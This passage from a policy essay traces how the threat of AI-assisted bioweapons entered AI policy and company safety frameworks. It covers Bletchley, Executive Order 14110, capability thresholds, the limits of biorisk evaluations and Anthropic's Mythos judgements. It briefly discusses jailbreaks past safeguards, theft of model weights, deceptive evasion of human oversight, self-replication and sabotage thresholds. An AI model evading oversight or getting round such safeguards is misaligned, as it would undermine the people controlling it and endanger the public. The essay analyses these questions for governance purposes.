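By the autumn the concern had reached heads of government. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists traces it from the MIT exercise, through a news story in the journal *Science* and many further reports, to Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who warned before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. Science|Business reported that the summit's announced agenda included access to information "which could undermine biosecurity". Around the same time the White House issued Executive Order 14110, which addressed biological weapons at length, and two days later Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons" that could endanger millions.

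At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. It attributes the most serious risks to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories said they were "especially concerned by such risks in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The general concern about capabilities still appears in the same paragraph as these examples, and cybersecurity is listed before biotechnology.

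The declaration cites no demonstration, which is normal for a diplomatic text but makes the causal story hard to prove. Chaudhry and Klein cite both the drug company's exercise and the MIT one, but theirs is an advocacy paper. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' account relies mainly on the order of events, which fits it only partly. Casagrande briefed the White House two months before the MIT exercise was published. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March, before either event.

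RAND also appears to have had a more direct channel to the White House. A hostile letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee quotes reporting by Politico that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts for the executive order, mainly for its fourth section. That section contains several of the provisions on biological weapons that CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found in the order. The letter treats RAND's role as a scandal, but one can doubt that judgment and still accept that RAND supplied drafts. If it did, the demonstrations may have mattered mainly because they made officials willing to listen to people who already had proposals ready.

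### The older fear of biological attack

Some of those proposals were much older than chatbots, which suggests a competing explanation for how the danger got into AI policy. Biosecurity specialists might have brought it in even if AI safety advocates had never told a story about an engineered disease.

Governments had worried about biological weapons for decades. The treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. In June 2001 former American officials and other public figures played the president's advisers in Dark Winter, a two-day exercise simulating a smallpox attack on the United States. They ran short of vaccine, argued over quarantine and lost control of the outbreak. Letters containing anthrax killed five people that autumn. In 2018 President Trump signed a National Biodefense Strategy that Congress had ordered the administration to write. He signed it on the anniversary of the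 anthrax attacks, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on the National Biodefense Strategy* (2018).

Exaggeration about biological weapons predates AI. Like the later AI demonstrations, Dark Winter made a possible attack vivid for people in power, and it depicted a worst case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites it, along with a 2021 exercise about an engineered mpox virus, in arguing that experts and policymakers tend to rehearse the extremes, even though real attackers have rarely used biological weapons and terrorists have used only crude ones.

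Some of the same institutions were involved in both periods. A centre at Johns Hopkins University helped to run Dark Winter. Its successor, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, brought AI companies, officials and nonprofits together on 29 November 2023, four weeks after Bletchley (*Advancing Governance Models for Frontier for AIxBio*, 2023). The Swiss conference was part of arms control work from the start. Soice and colleagues note that experts had known since 2006 how important it was to screen all DNA orders, yet many companies still didn't do it. CSET thought readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an order about AI, but biosecurity specialists had been asking for such rules for 17 years, and AI gave them an opportunity to get them adopted.

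On this evidence, the fear of biological attack came from part of the biosecurity community rather than from AI safety. Biosecurity specialists disagreed about chatbots. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that AI can't replace the hands-on skill gained in a laboratory. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins centre stressed how hard it is to predict what a pathogen will do once it spreads among people. Semafor's reporter noticed that AI researchers who worried about biological weapons rarely mentioned these objections. The specialists whom AI companies and the White House listened to included some of the more worried ones, such as Casagrande.

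The two communities weren't fully independent. Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supported both AI safety and biosecurity groups, and it funded the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices. Most likely, the two communities' efforts merged. The biosecurity community had identified the danger and supplied experts and several ready-made policies, while AI companies claimed that the danger was about to get worse and paid for some of the research behind that claim. DNA screening might have stayed a specialist cause without the companies, and Amodei would have had little to show the Senate beyond a forecast about computing power if biosecurity specialists hadn't been involved.

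### Why officials could act on it

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott used the word "legibility" for the way governments simplify a society so that they can count it, tax it and manage it. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers made people, goods and land legible to distant officials. In one of his examples, German foresters who cared about timber replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which were easy to measure and at first very productive. Later generations of trees did badly because the foresters had cleared away much of what kept the soil healthy, which they had never counted.

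In AI policy, a danger is legible if officials and company leaders can easily understand it, measure it and assign it to someone. Biological weapons were unusually legible in 2023. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has since used the same term to sort the field's problems.

In the American government, health agencies, defence laboratories and a White House office for pandemic preparedness were already responsible for pathogen threats, and the 2018 strategy had set up a process to coordinate such bodies. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes federal oversight of listed agents and toxins, with a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance for laboratory work. Lawmakers writing a rule about AI and biology could borrow the definitions in those lists.

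Companies could also find people to grade a test. In Anthropic's later trials, biodefence experts marked the attack plans using a detailed rubric, and they could do so without first settling a philosophical question. Officials could count deaths, too, and put the figure in a budget request. Soice and colleagues put the toll of Covid-19 at 20 million or more, considerably higher than they would expect from a large nuclear device in a major city.

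Loss of control did badly on all of these in 2023. No particular agency was responsible for it, and there was no list of controlled items. Testing had barely begun, and Amodei could point only to Anthropic's own evaluations for precursors of the danger and to nonprofits "attempting to develop such tests". There was also no past event from which to estimate a death toll. An official who took both dangers equally seriously would still have found it much easier to do something about the pathogen.

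### Contagion and cheap materials

Officials may choose a danger because it is easy to handle, but that danger may also be the one that most deserves attention. In September 2025 Anthropic gave two substantive reasons for prioritising biological risks. The first was severity, because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, unlike weapons whose effects stay local. The second was that the materials had become easier to get. The cost and difficulty of assembling laboratory supplies had incidentally protected the public, but cheaper synthetic DNA and standardised kits had weakened that protection. If AI also supplied the missing knowledge, neither materials nor expertise would remain a barrier.

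Anthropic published this two years after Amodei's testimony, so it might be a justification for a choice the company had already made. But the first reason isn't new, since Amodei defended the same priority in 2023 by citing the "mix of imminence and severity". The second is open to dispute, because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that skill in handling living organisms has always been a greater barrier than materials, in which case cheaper supplies matter less. Anthropic's laboratory pilot partly answers this objection. Everyone in it did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, but the pilot was small, so it only hints that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle than many people assume.

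Comparing biological weapons with other dangers helps show how much legibility mattered and how much substance did. Nuclear weapons are at least as legible, with their own agencies, strict control lists, expert laboratories and a death toll from 1945. AI companies still didn't put them first, so legibility alone doesn't explain the choice. Anthropic's second reason does, since bomb material is still extremely hard to get. Secrecy may also have played a part, because company staff can't easily test a model on classified knowledge. Chemical weapons are about as legible as biological ones, but Anthropic's first reason separates the two, because a chemical doesn't spread from person to person.

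The substantive reasons explain well why biology came first within the CBRN category. They explain much less well why the category as a whole came ahead of loss of control, which Amodei thought could threaten humanity itself. In his testimony, he held loss of control back because it was distant and because it was hard for policymakers to approach, and the second of these reasons is about legibility.

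Anthropic described an AI-assisted biological attack as unlikely but very damaging, and acknowledged a "healthy debate" among its staff about the size of the risk.

### The charge of premature regulation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, thought the warnings about AI and bioterrorism had been a false alarm. In *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson*, published in April 2024, it accused scientists and technology companies of reversing their position. In 2023 they had warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism easy, and some had wanted to ban open models, which anyone can download and modify. But in January 2024 RAND found that then-current models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, and an American commission on biotechnology reached a similar view. OpenAI found that GPT-4, its best model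 at the time, gave "at most" a slight advantage, as Semafor reported. ITIF concluded that lawmakers should rely on ordinary biosecurity rules, which apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

ITIF was right about the studies, but their findings about the "current generation" of models don't refute the main warning, which was a forecast about later models. Amodei had told the Senate that the models of 2023 were incomplete and unreliable, and that the danger was two to three years away. The findings do count against the claim that chatbots had already made bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", a phrase from a 2023 headline that ITIF quotes.

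Later evidence went against ITIF. In June, Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding bioweapons development* that OpenAI expected its coming models to be more dangerous. That September, Anthropic addressed the earlier null result, from a 2023 experiment similar in design to its own trials, which had found no significant difference between attack plans written with a chatbot and those written with the internet alone. Anthropic attributed the clear advantage that Claude gave in its own trials to two years of progress in the models. That is close to what Amodei had predicted, at least for written plans.

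Some of ITIF's argument still holds. The later studies show that models improved, but not that the 2023 proposals would have been good law. A ban on open models would have had major drawbacks when the best evidence showed little or no effect. Semafor describes a discouraging precedent from 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein tried to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing. Congress eventually passed a narrow version, which seems to have achieved little. ITIF's preferred remedy, biosecurity rules that don't depend on the technology, also overlaps with the DNA screening that Soice and colleagues wanted, so the two sides disagreed more about how alarmed to be than about what to do about DNA orders.

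### Cyber takes the lead in 2026

A striking demonstration can move one danger up the agenda, and a demonstration of another can displace it, as happened in 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals, and cyber risk rose to the top of the American AI agenda. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* recounts what followed. Anthropic first gave selected companies and agencies early access so they could repair their systems. Two months later it released a related model, Fable, to the public, and officials feared that users would get around the safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions.

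AI company leaders don't seem to have changed their minds about the worst danger. In the first week of June, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to "establish or expand" cybersecurity programmes, as quoted in BizPac Review's *Top AI execs urge Congress to safeguard against biological weapons* (2026). Fortune's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026) reported that the heads of rival AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed a joint warning to Congress about biological weapons the same week. A month later, Axios reported that almost every AI leader privately names a killer pathogen as their chief fear.

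Official attention had shifted toward cyber while the insiders' ranking had not changed, which is hard to explain if expert judgement of severity alone sets the agenda. The greater ease of observing cyber ability can partly explain the shift. A model that breaks into a test system has done the harmful thing, or something very close to it. In biology, as SecureBio points out, a person must still get materials and make them work in a laboratory, so the danger is likely to grow gradually, with no single clear threshold. But if ease of measurement alone set the agenda, cyber would have led from the beginning. The fact that biology received so much attention first is some evidence that severity matters too.

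Researchers outside the companies gave a more mixed ranking in a survey described by Axios, in which 272 of them assessed 24 risks from AI. Even assuming efforts to reduce the risks, they put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and 12% for AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a large cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

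Biological risk was easy to assign and looked manageable because government bodies already existed to handle it, but concern about the risk did not keep those bodies staffed or open. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House had earlier removed all the staff from its pandemic preparedness office, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa that spring. The administration had also closed a health security unit at the National Security Council. Former officials said the government had lost much of its expertise, even as it was using AI to speed up work on defences against future pandemics.

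Biosecurity advocates have meanwhile started citing the cyber case to illustrate their own concerns. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) quotes a safety expert's warning of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio". SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with which two of the MIT paper's five authors were affiliated, complains that policymakers tend to act only after "a single release, demo, or jailbreak" surprises them, and wants independent testing in place before that happens in biology. But if biological danger grows gradually, as SecureBio's own account of the difference between the two fields suggests, there may never be one model whose release makes it obvious.

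## From example to capability threshold in company safety frameworks

If the biological danger grows gradually, someone has to choose the point at which stronger precautions begin. AI companies did so before lawmakers, in the safety frameworks they started publishing in September 2023. A year later, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024) explained the thinking behind those frameworks to a wider public. Holden Karnofsky had worked with METR to define the frameworks and was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He was married to the president of Anthropic, as he disclosed, so he was not a neutral observer. But his paper shows more plainly than any company document how a pathogen scenario becomes something to test for.

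### An attacker with a budget

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer will have certain protections in place, and will delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire, another name for a capability threshold. People can agree on such a promise even if they disagree about when, or whether, models will become dangerous, because a developer whose models stay harmless has to do little beyond testing them.

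Karnofsky works through one commitment in detail, covering an AI model that acts as an expert adviser to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the paper's endnotes, Karnofsky describes the person as probably having a college education but no deep expertise, and "perhaps $50,000 and six months". He says a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He sets no figure for a catastrophe, but for comparison he cites an estimate of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19.

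Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer may offer it only with safeguards that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards.

An appendix calls this scenario an "illustrative example", and by the removal test it is one, because the if-then form would work just as well with an attack on a power grid. The details would not carry over, though, and a developer needs details to keep its commitment, because nobody can test a model for catastrophic misuse in general. Someone has to decide how much the attacker knows, how long the attack takes and how often it succeeds. Once a developer has written them into a commitment, those choices determine what its staff look for.

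Karnofsky wrote that many of the tests and protections then in use "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two". He doubted that voluntary promises would hold back companies chasing large profits, and he thought no test would fully rule out a dangerous capability. He would not use the if-then form for harms that build up through many small incidents. He also conceded that the most important risks might be ones nobody had thought of yet, which is close to the general capability concern. He replied that some protections, such as better security for a model's weights, would help even against dangers that no framework covers.

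### How companies worded their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published biological thresholds by the time Karnofsky wrote. Anthropic's 2023 wording covered any model that would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", with biological weapons as the first area of work. OpenAI's threshold for High risk, from the same year, covered a model that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, create a CBRN threat. It also covered a model that helped an expert develop a new kind of threat. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold, "Bio amateur enablement", covered a model that enabled a non-expert to develop known biological threats.

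None of the three gave a success rate. They used the phrases "meaningfully improved assistance" or "significantly enabling" someone. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a second paper from that December, Karnofsky (2024) warned that such phrases would leave too much room for interpretation once models began to do well on easy tests.

The December paper proposed six thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons (one for a novice and one for a state weapons programme of moderate means), two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion, and one for the automation of AI research. Karnofsky wanted each capability to carry a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He also wanted each to require protections that take a long time to build, and to be testable in principle. To avoid "entirely speculative scenarios", he mostly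 kept to things that some human experts can already do.

Those filters are sensible for a rule, but they exclude much of the concern about general capabilities, which is largely about systems that outperform every human expert. Skill at planning, coordination and evading oversight appears only in a list of further possibilities. Karnofsky relied on the threshold for AI research to cover some of the gap, since a model that could automate that research might soon become dangerous in many other ways.

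Later company frameworks describe their attackers more fully. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two weapons thresholds, which its staff call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. For CB-2, Anthropic pictures a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19.

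OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and reduced its capability levels to two. OpenAI explained that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while Critical capability could open new ones. Under the framework, the company releases a High model only after safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards during development as well for a Critical model. Its concern about biology still centered on novices. Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI said its coming models would probably reach High, it was especially worried about users with little or no scientific training.

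Both companies have also narrowed the CBRN category. Anthropic's current thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI has moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research topics.

Other dangers have thresholds too. Anthropic has thresholds for AI systems that could sabotage important work in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, and for the automation of research. The sabotage threshold gets serious attention, with over sixty pages on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI does have one, and another for AI that improves itself. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model.

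OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025. A year later it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements. The new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, as well as for cyber and CBRN. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach.

Some thresholds lead to firmer action than others. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists what Anthropic promises to do regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic will maintain filters, access controls and security for chemical and biological weapons, while for sabotage it will describe what its models can do and how it monitors them.

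### From a catastrophe to a question set

Karnofsky describes an ideal test of a weapons threshold. Talented people without expertise get the model, a moderate budget and basic equipment, and try to make and release a weapon, while a control group tries without the model. No one could run this test, so evaluators use substitutes, and the easiest ones to run differ greatly from the real task of making and releasing a weapon.

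The CB-1 threshold, too, is a substitute: it replaces the catastrophe to be prevented with the success of one kind of attacker, a novice. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many people try. If ten people tried in a decade, each with a 10% chance, we would expect one success. With the same model, there would be none if nobody tried or if DNA companies caught every order. Karnofsky accepts that strict controls on materials could make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. The novice's success rate also doesn't measure the risk from skilled teams or from an AI system acting alone.

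Evaluators then use harmless laboratory tasks, often shortened, as a proxy for the novice's success. These tasks leave out obtaining materials, avoiding the police and persisting through months of failure. They also split a long process into pieces, which can make uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose the process has five stages and a novice has a 60% chance of completing each. The chance of finishing all five is about 8%. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 75%, the chance of finishing triples to about 24%, but a trial of any single stage would show a gain of only 15 percentage points. Testing stages separately can also overstate uplift if one stage defeats nearly everyone and the model can't help with it, because gains on the other four would barely raise the chance of finishing.

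Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so evaluators often ask people for a written plan instead. Experts judge whether the plan looks workable, but nobody tests it. Writing a plan requires no equipment or skill with living cells.

The cheapest substitute is a set of questions that a computer can mark. A real attacker would have to know what to ask, recognise wrong answers and fit many answers together, but a question set removes that work. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio and others, is closer to practice than most because it asks about problems that arise during laboratory work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% in 2026. Its score is about two and a half times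 the experts' average, but this does not mean that it is two and a half times as good at virology.

These substitutes are better evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability than that it has one. Each is meant to be easier than the task it stands for, so a model that fails the question set would almost certainly fail to guide a novice to a weapon. When models did badly, simple tests were enough to reassure their developers. A good score is much harder to interpret, because the model may still fail at the parts of the task that the test leaves out.

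Karnofsky's December paper proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within a year or so. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. He argued that if the model succeeded, developers should assume a strong possibility that it had the dangerous capability.

### What the trials with people found

Claude Opus 4 gave people a large advantage in Anthropic's planning trials, but it is hard to say how close the advantage came to a dangerous level. Ho and Berg report that the internet group's baseline score was 25% and that Anthropic would have seen "significant additional risk" if Claude had multiplied the score by five. Five times 25% is 125%, so either the scale goes above 100% or nobody could have reached that level. Anthropic had not published the scale or the marking rubric.

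Its 2024 laboratory pilot had only eight participants, too few to have much chance of detecting any uplift. If four had used Claude and all succeeded, while only one of the other four did, the difference would still not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

By September 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study. The following February, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

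This is the strongest public evidence against the idea that those models could turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. Models of about the same age had clearly improved written plans, so the result also shows that better plans don't necessarily lead to better laboratory work. But a trial of 153 people is too small to rule out a moderate effect on a difficult task. If half of them had AI help, and that help doubled the success rate from 10% to 20%, a trial of this size would miss the difference more often than not.

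Newer models had also come out before the results appeared. Anthropic (2026) wrote that month that an extensive laboratory trial it had supported remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A null result from mid-2025 is therefore weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

### Acting because nobody could rule it out

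In May 2025, before the large trial was finished, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had defined in advance for models past certain thresholds. Anthropic modeled the name on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The deployment measures mainly block a narrow range of help with CBRN weapons, using classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. The security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights.

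Read strictly, an if-then commitment requires protections only after someone shows that a model has the capability. Anthropic reversed the burden of proof by acting because it could no longer rule the capability out. That is reasonable for a danger this severe as long as the protections are cheap, and Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at a reasonable cost.

The novice scenario also influenced who the protections were meant to stop. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed its policy so that ASL-3 security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the CBRN danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they would be more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, than through theft. This reasoning holds for novices but not for a foreign weapons programme, which needs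 only one stolen copy. Karnofsky had hoped that strong security would also protect against unlisted dangers, but Anthropic fitted the security to the listed CBRN danger.

By February 2026 Anthropic had concluded that its thresholds had not created the agreement about risk it had hoped for. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had wanted to use a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act, but found that its uncertainty weakened its public case. For future capability levels, the new policy mostly calls for a strong argument from developers that the risk is contained, rather than a fixed list of controls.

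### The judgements on Claude Mythos

The hardest judgements about biological capability in 2026 concerned the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, treats the model as having CB-1 capability almost by default. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this is "much less clear" than it was for earlier models.

The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists used Mythos 5 to design a strategy for protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each biologist was paired with an expert in using language models, and the pairs had 16 hours. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would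 have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

Six pairs are too few to show that the model wiped out the specialists' advantage, though the result would not be surprising if it had. If all six pairs were equally good, generalist pairs would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every pair used the model, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a comparison with people working unaided.

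Two other trials tested weapons planning on paper. In one, seven chemists with the model did better than three who had only the internet. In the other, five teams of three reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan.

Anthropic kept the model below CB-2 mainly because it was poor at original ideas and at strategy. It tended to follow whatever plan a user proposed, sometimes carrying out steps it had already identified as flawed, and its first estimates were too optimistic. Nobody tested its biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so reviewers judged the designs by how convincing they looked.

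The threshold had changed two weeks earlier. Anthropic (2026) says it revised CB-2 in May "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz objects that the new wording counts only the replacement of scarce experts and ignores other ways a model might help someone make a new weapon. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could speed up expert teams and materially raise their chances of success, which a broader threshold might have counted. The timing also looks bad. But Anthropic took precautions despite the verdict. It released the public version of the model, Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that passed advanced biology questions to a weaker model, and it planned to give only vetted researchers access to the full biological abilities.

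In August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because those filters were stopping too much legitimate scientific work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company still barred dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology. The filters also don't protect against theft. Anthropic acknowledged in June that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unguarded model, for example by stealing its weights.

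In September, Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November judgment but doubted that tests like these would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, with strong biology safeguards on the public model and an application process for biomedical organisations that want the other model.

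### Thin evidence and blunt tests

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2025) reviewed the research behind these worries and found much of it speculative, immature in its methods or short on detail. The paper argued that the available studies did not show that the models of the time posed an immediate risk.

Better studies have appeared since, but they have not settled the matter. The planning trials support concern about the risk, while the 153-person trial supports scepticism. Karnofsky would answer that an if-then commitment doesn't require agreement about how soon the danger will arrive. That is a good defence of making the commitment but a weaker defence of acting on it, because protections that block real research do harm in order to guard against a risk that nobody has measured well.

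Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, studied AI companies' biological evaluations. Question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and models had scored nearly perfectly on most of the public sets. Companies described many of their other tests so briefly that outsiders had to take the results on trust. Some of that secrecy keeps dangerous information from attackers, but that doesn't explain why a company would leave out the range of a score. Companies may also have a motive to test less rigorously, since a bad result means extra work and delay. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for a pair of comparable models. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

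They also thought the tests did little to answer the most sceptical experts, who stress hands-on skill and the difficulty of getting a well-equipped laboratory unnoticed. But they suspected that the sceptics overstated the importance of hands-on skill, and noted that many people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that a chatbot could help an amateur make a weapon. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the evaluations could not rule out the possibility.

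Their two conclusions are compatible, but together they make the threshold an odd target. If passing the tests proves little and models are no longer likely to fail them, every strong model will get the same result from now on. The decision then depends on slow trials and the opinions of small panels of experts.

### The attackers a novice threshold leaves out

The early thresholds focused on novices because there are so many of them. Karnofsky cites an estimate given to Congress that about 30,000 people could already assemble a certain kind of virus. If AI gave 30 million people the same ability, and the same tiny fraction of them wanted to use it, the number of potential attackers would rise a thousandfold. Making the original 30,000 more skilled could not plausibly add as many attacks.

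Helping experts might make worse attacks possible, because a skilled team could attempt a weapon that no novice could manage with any amount of advice. Such a team may also get more out of the model. Anthropic's chemistry testers found that the more expertise a user had, the more help Mythos 5 could provide. The company adds that getting the best scientific work out of a model still usually takes substantial knowledge of both the science and the model. A trial that recruits only beginners will miss this, so the danger from experts could increase even if the results for novices are reassuring.

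Companies have partly responded to this criticism. OpenAI's 2023 framework already covered models that helped an expert develop a new threat. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for state weapons programmes, which has since been replaced by CB-2. But the risk from skilled attackers is harder to test. Researchers can recruit 153 novices, but the expertise that CB-2 concerns may belong to only a few hundred people in the world, most of whom are busy with other work. Judgements about the most dangerous attackers will therefore probably still depend on exercises with a handful of participants.

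## Where the example sits in laws and codes

Anthropic could revise its CB-2 threshold on its own. Legislators can rarely change a law as easily, so their choice of where to put the biological example has longer-lasting effects.

A catastrophe example can appear in five parts of a rule. The scope trigger determines which models or developers the rule covers. The definition of harm sets what counts as a catastrophe, usually by a number of deaths or a sum of money, and sometimes also by cause. The list of named risks attaches duties to particular categories, such as biological weapons. The last two parts are the tests and the safeguards that the rule requires.

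Drafters often define a law's scope in general terms and its requirements in specific ones. Imagine a fire law that covers every building open to the public but tells inspectors to check only the kitchens. A theatre would get its certificate without anyone checking the stage curtains, yet anyone who read only the law's first page would think it dealt with theatre fires. AI rules easily take this form because a count of training operations is general, while a test has to be for something specific.

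A regulator can usually act on a danger that isn't on a list if the list is introduced by "such as", but not if it is introduced by "only" or "any of the following". The removal test for arguments also works on rules. A reader can strike out the words about biological weapons and see what a developer still has to do.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Later American drafters borrowed the order's compute threshold, so its wording remained in use after the revocation.

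Section 3(k), as printed in the Federal Register (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition describes three ways a model could pose such a risk. It could make CBRN weapons much easier for non-experts to produce or acquire, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

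The definition introduces those three descriptions with "such as by", so a model that posed a serious risk in some fourth way would still have met it. By the removal test, the CBRN clause is therefore only an illustration here. The definition lists evasion of human control as an equal example, which was not an obvious choice in 2023. Three months earlier, Amodei had ranked tests for escape from control below tests for misuse.

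The definition was also based on what a model could do, so a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities.

Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on these models. Officials couldn't easily apply such a definition to a model that didn't exist yet, so the order required the Secretary to set technical conditions. In the meantime, it used thresholds based on the number of training operations, which a company can count in advance. The thresholds were 10^26 operations for any model and 10^23 for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data.

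The biological example changed who had to report because the order gave it a lower threshold. The order set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on computer code or for models built to act on their own. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes and the general one in about eleven and a half days. Peppin and colleagues, who doubted the evidence for the biological danger, cited the lower threshold as an example of how far the concern had already influenced policy.

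Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-teaming done under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Until NIST wrote that guidance, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

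This list is fairly wide, but it differs from the one in the definition. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as deceptive evasion of control. It adds self-replication, probably because a tester can look for it more directly. The interim duty required companies to report tests but not to run them, so a company that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that subject.

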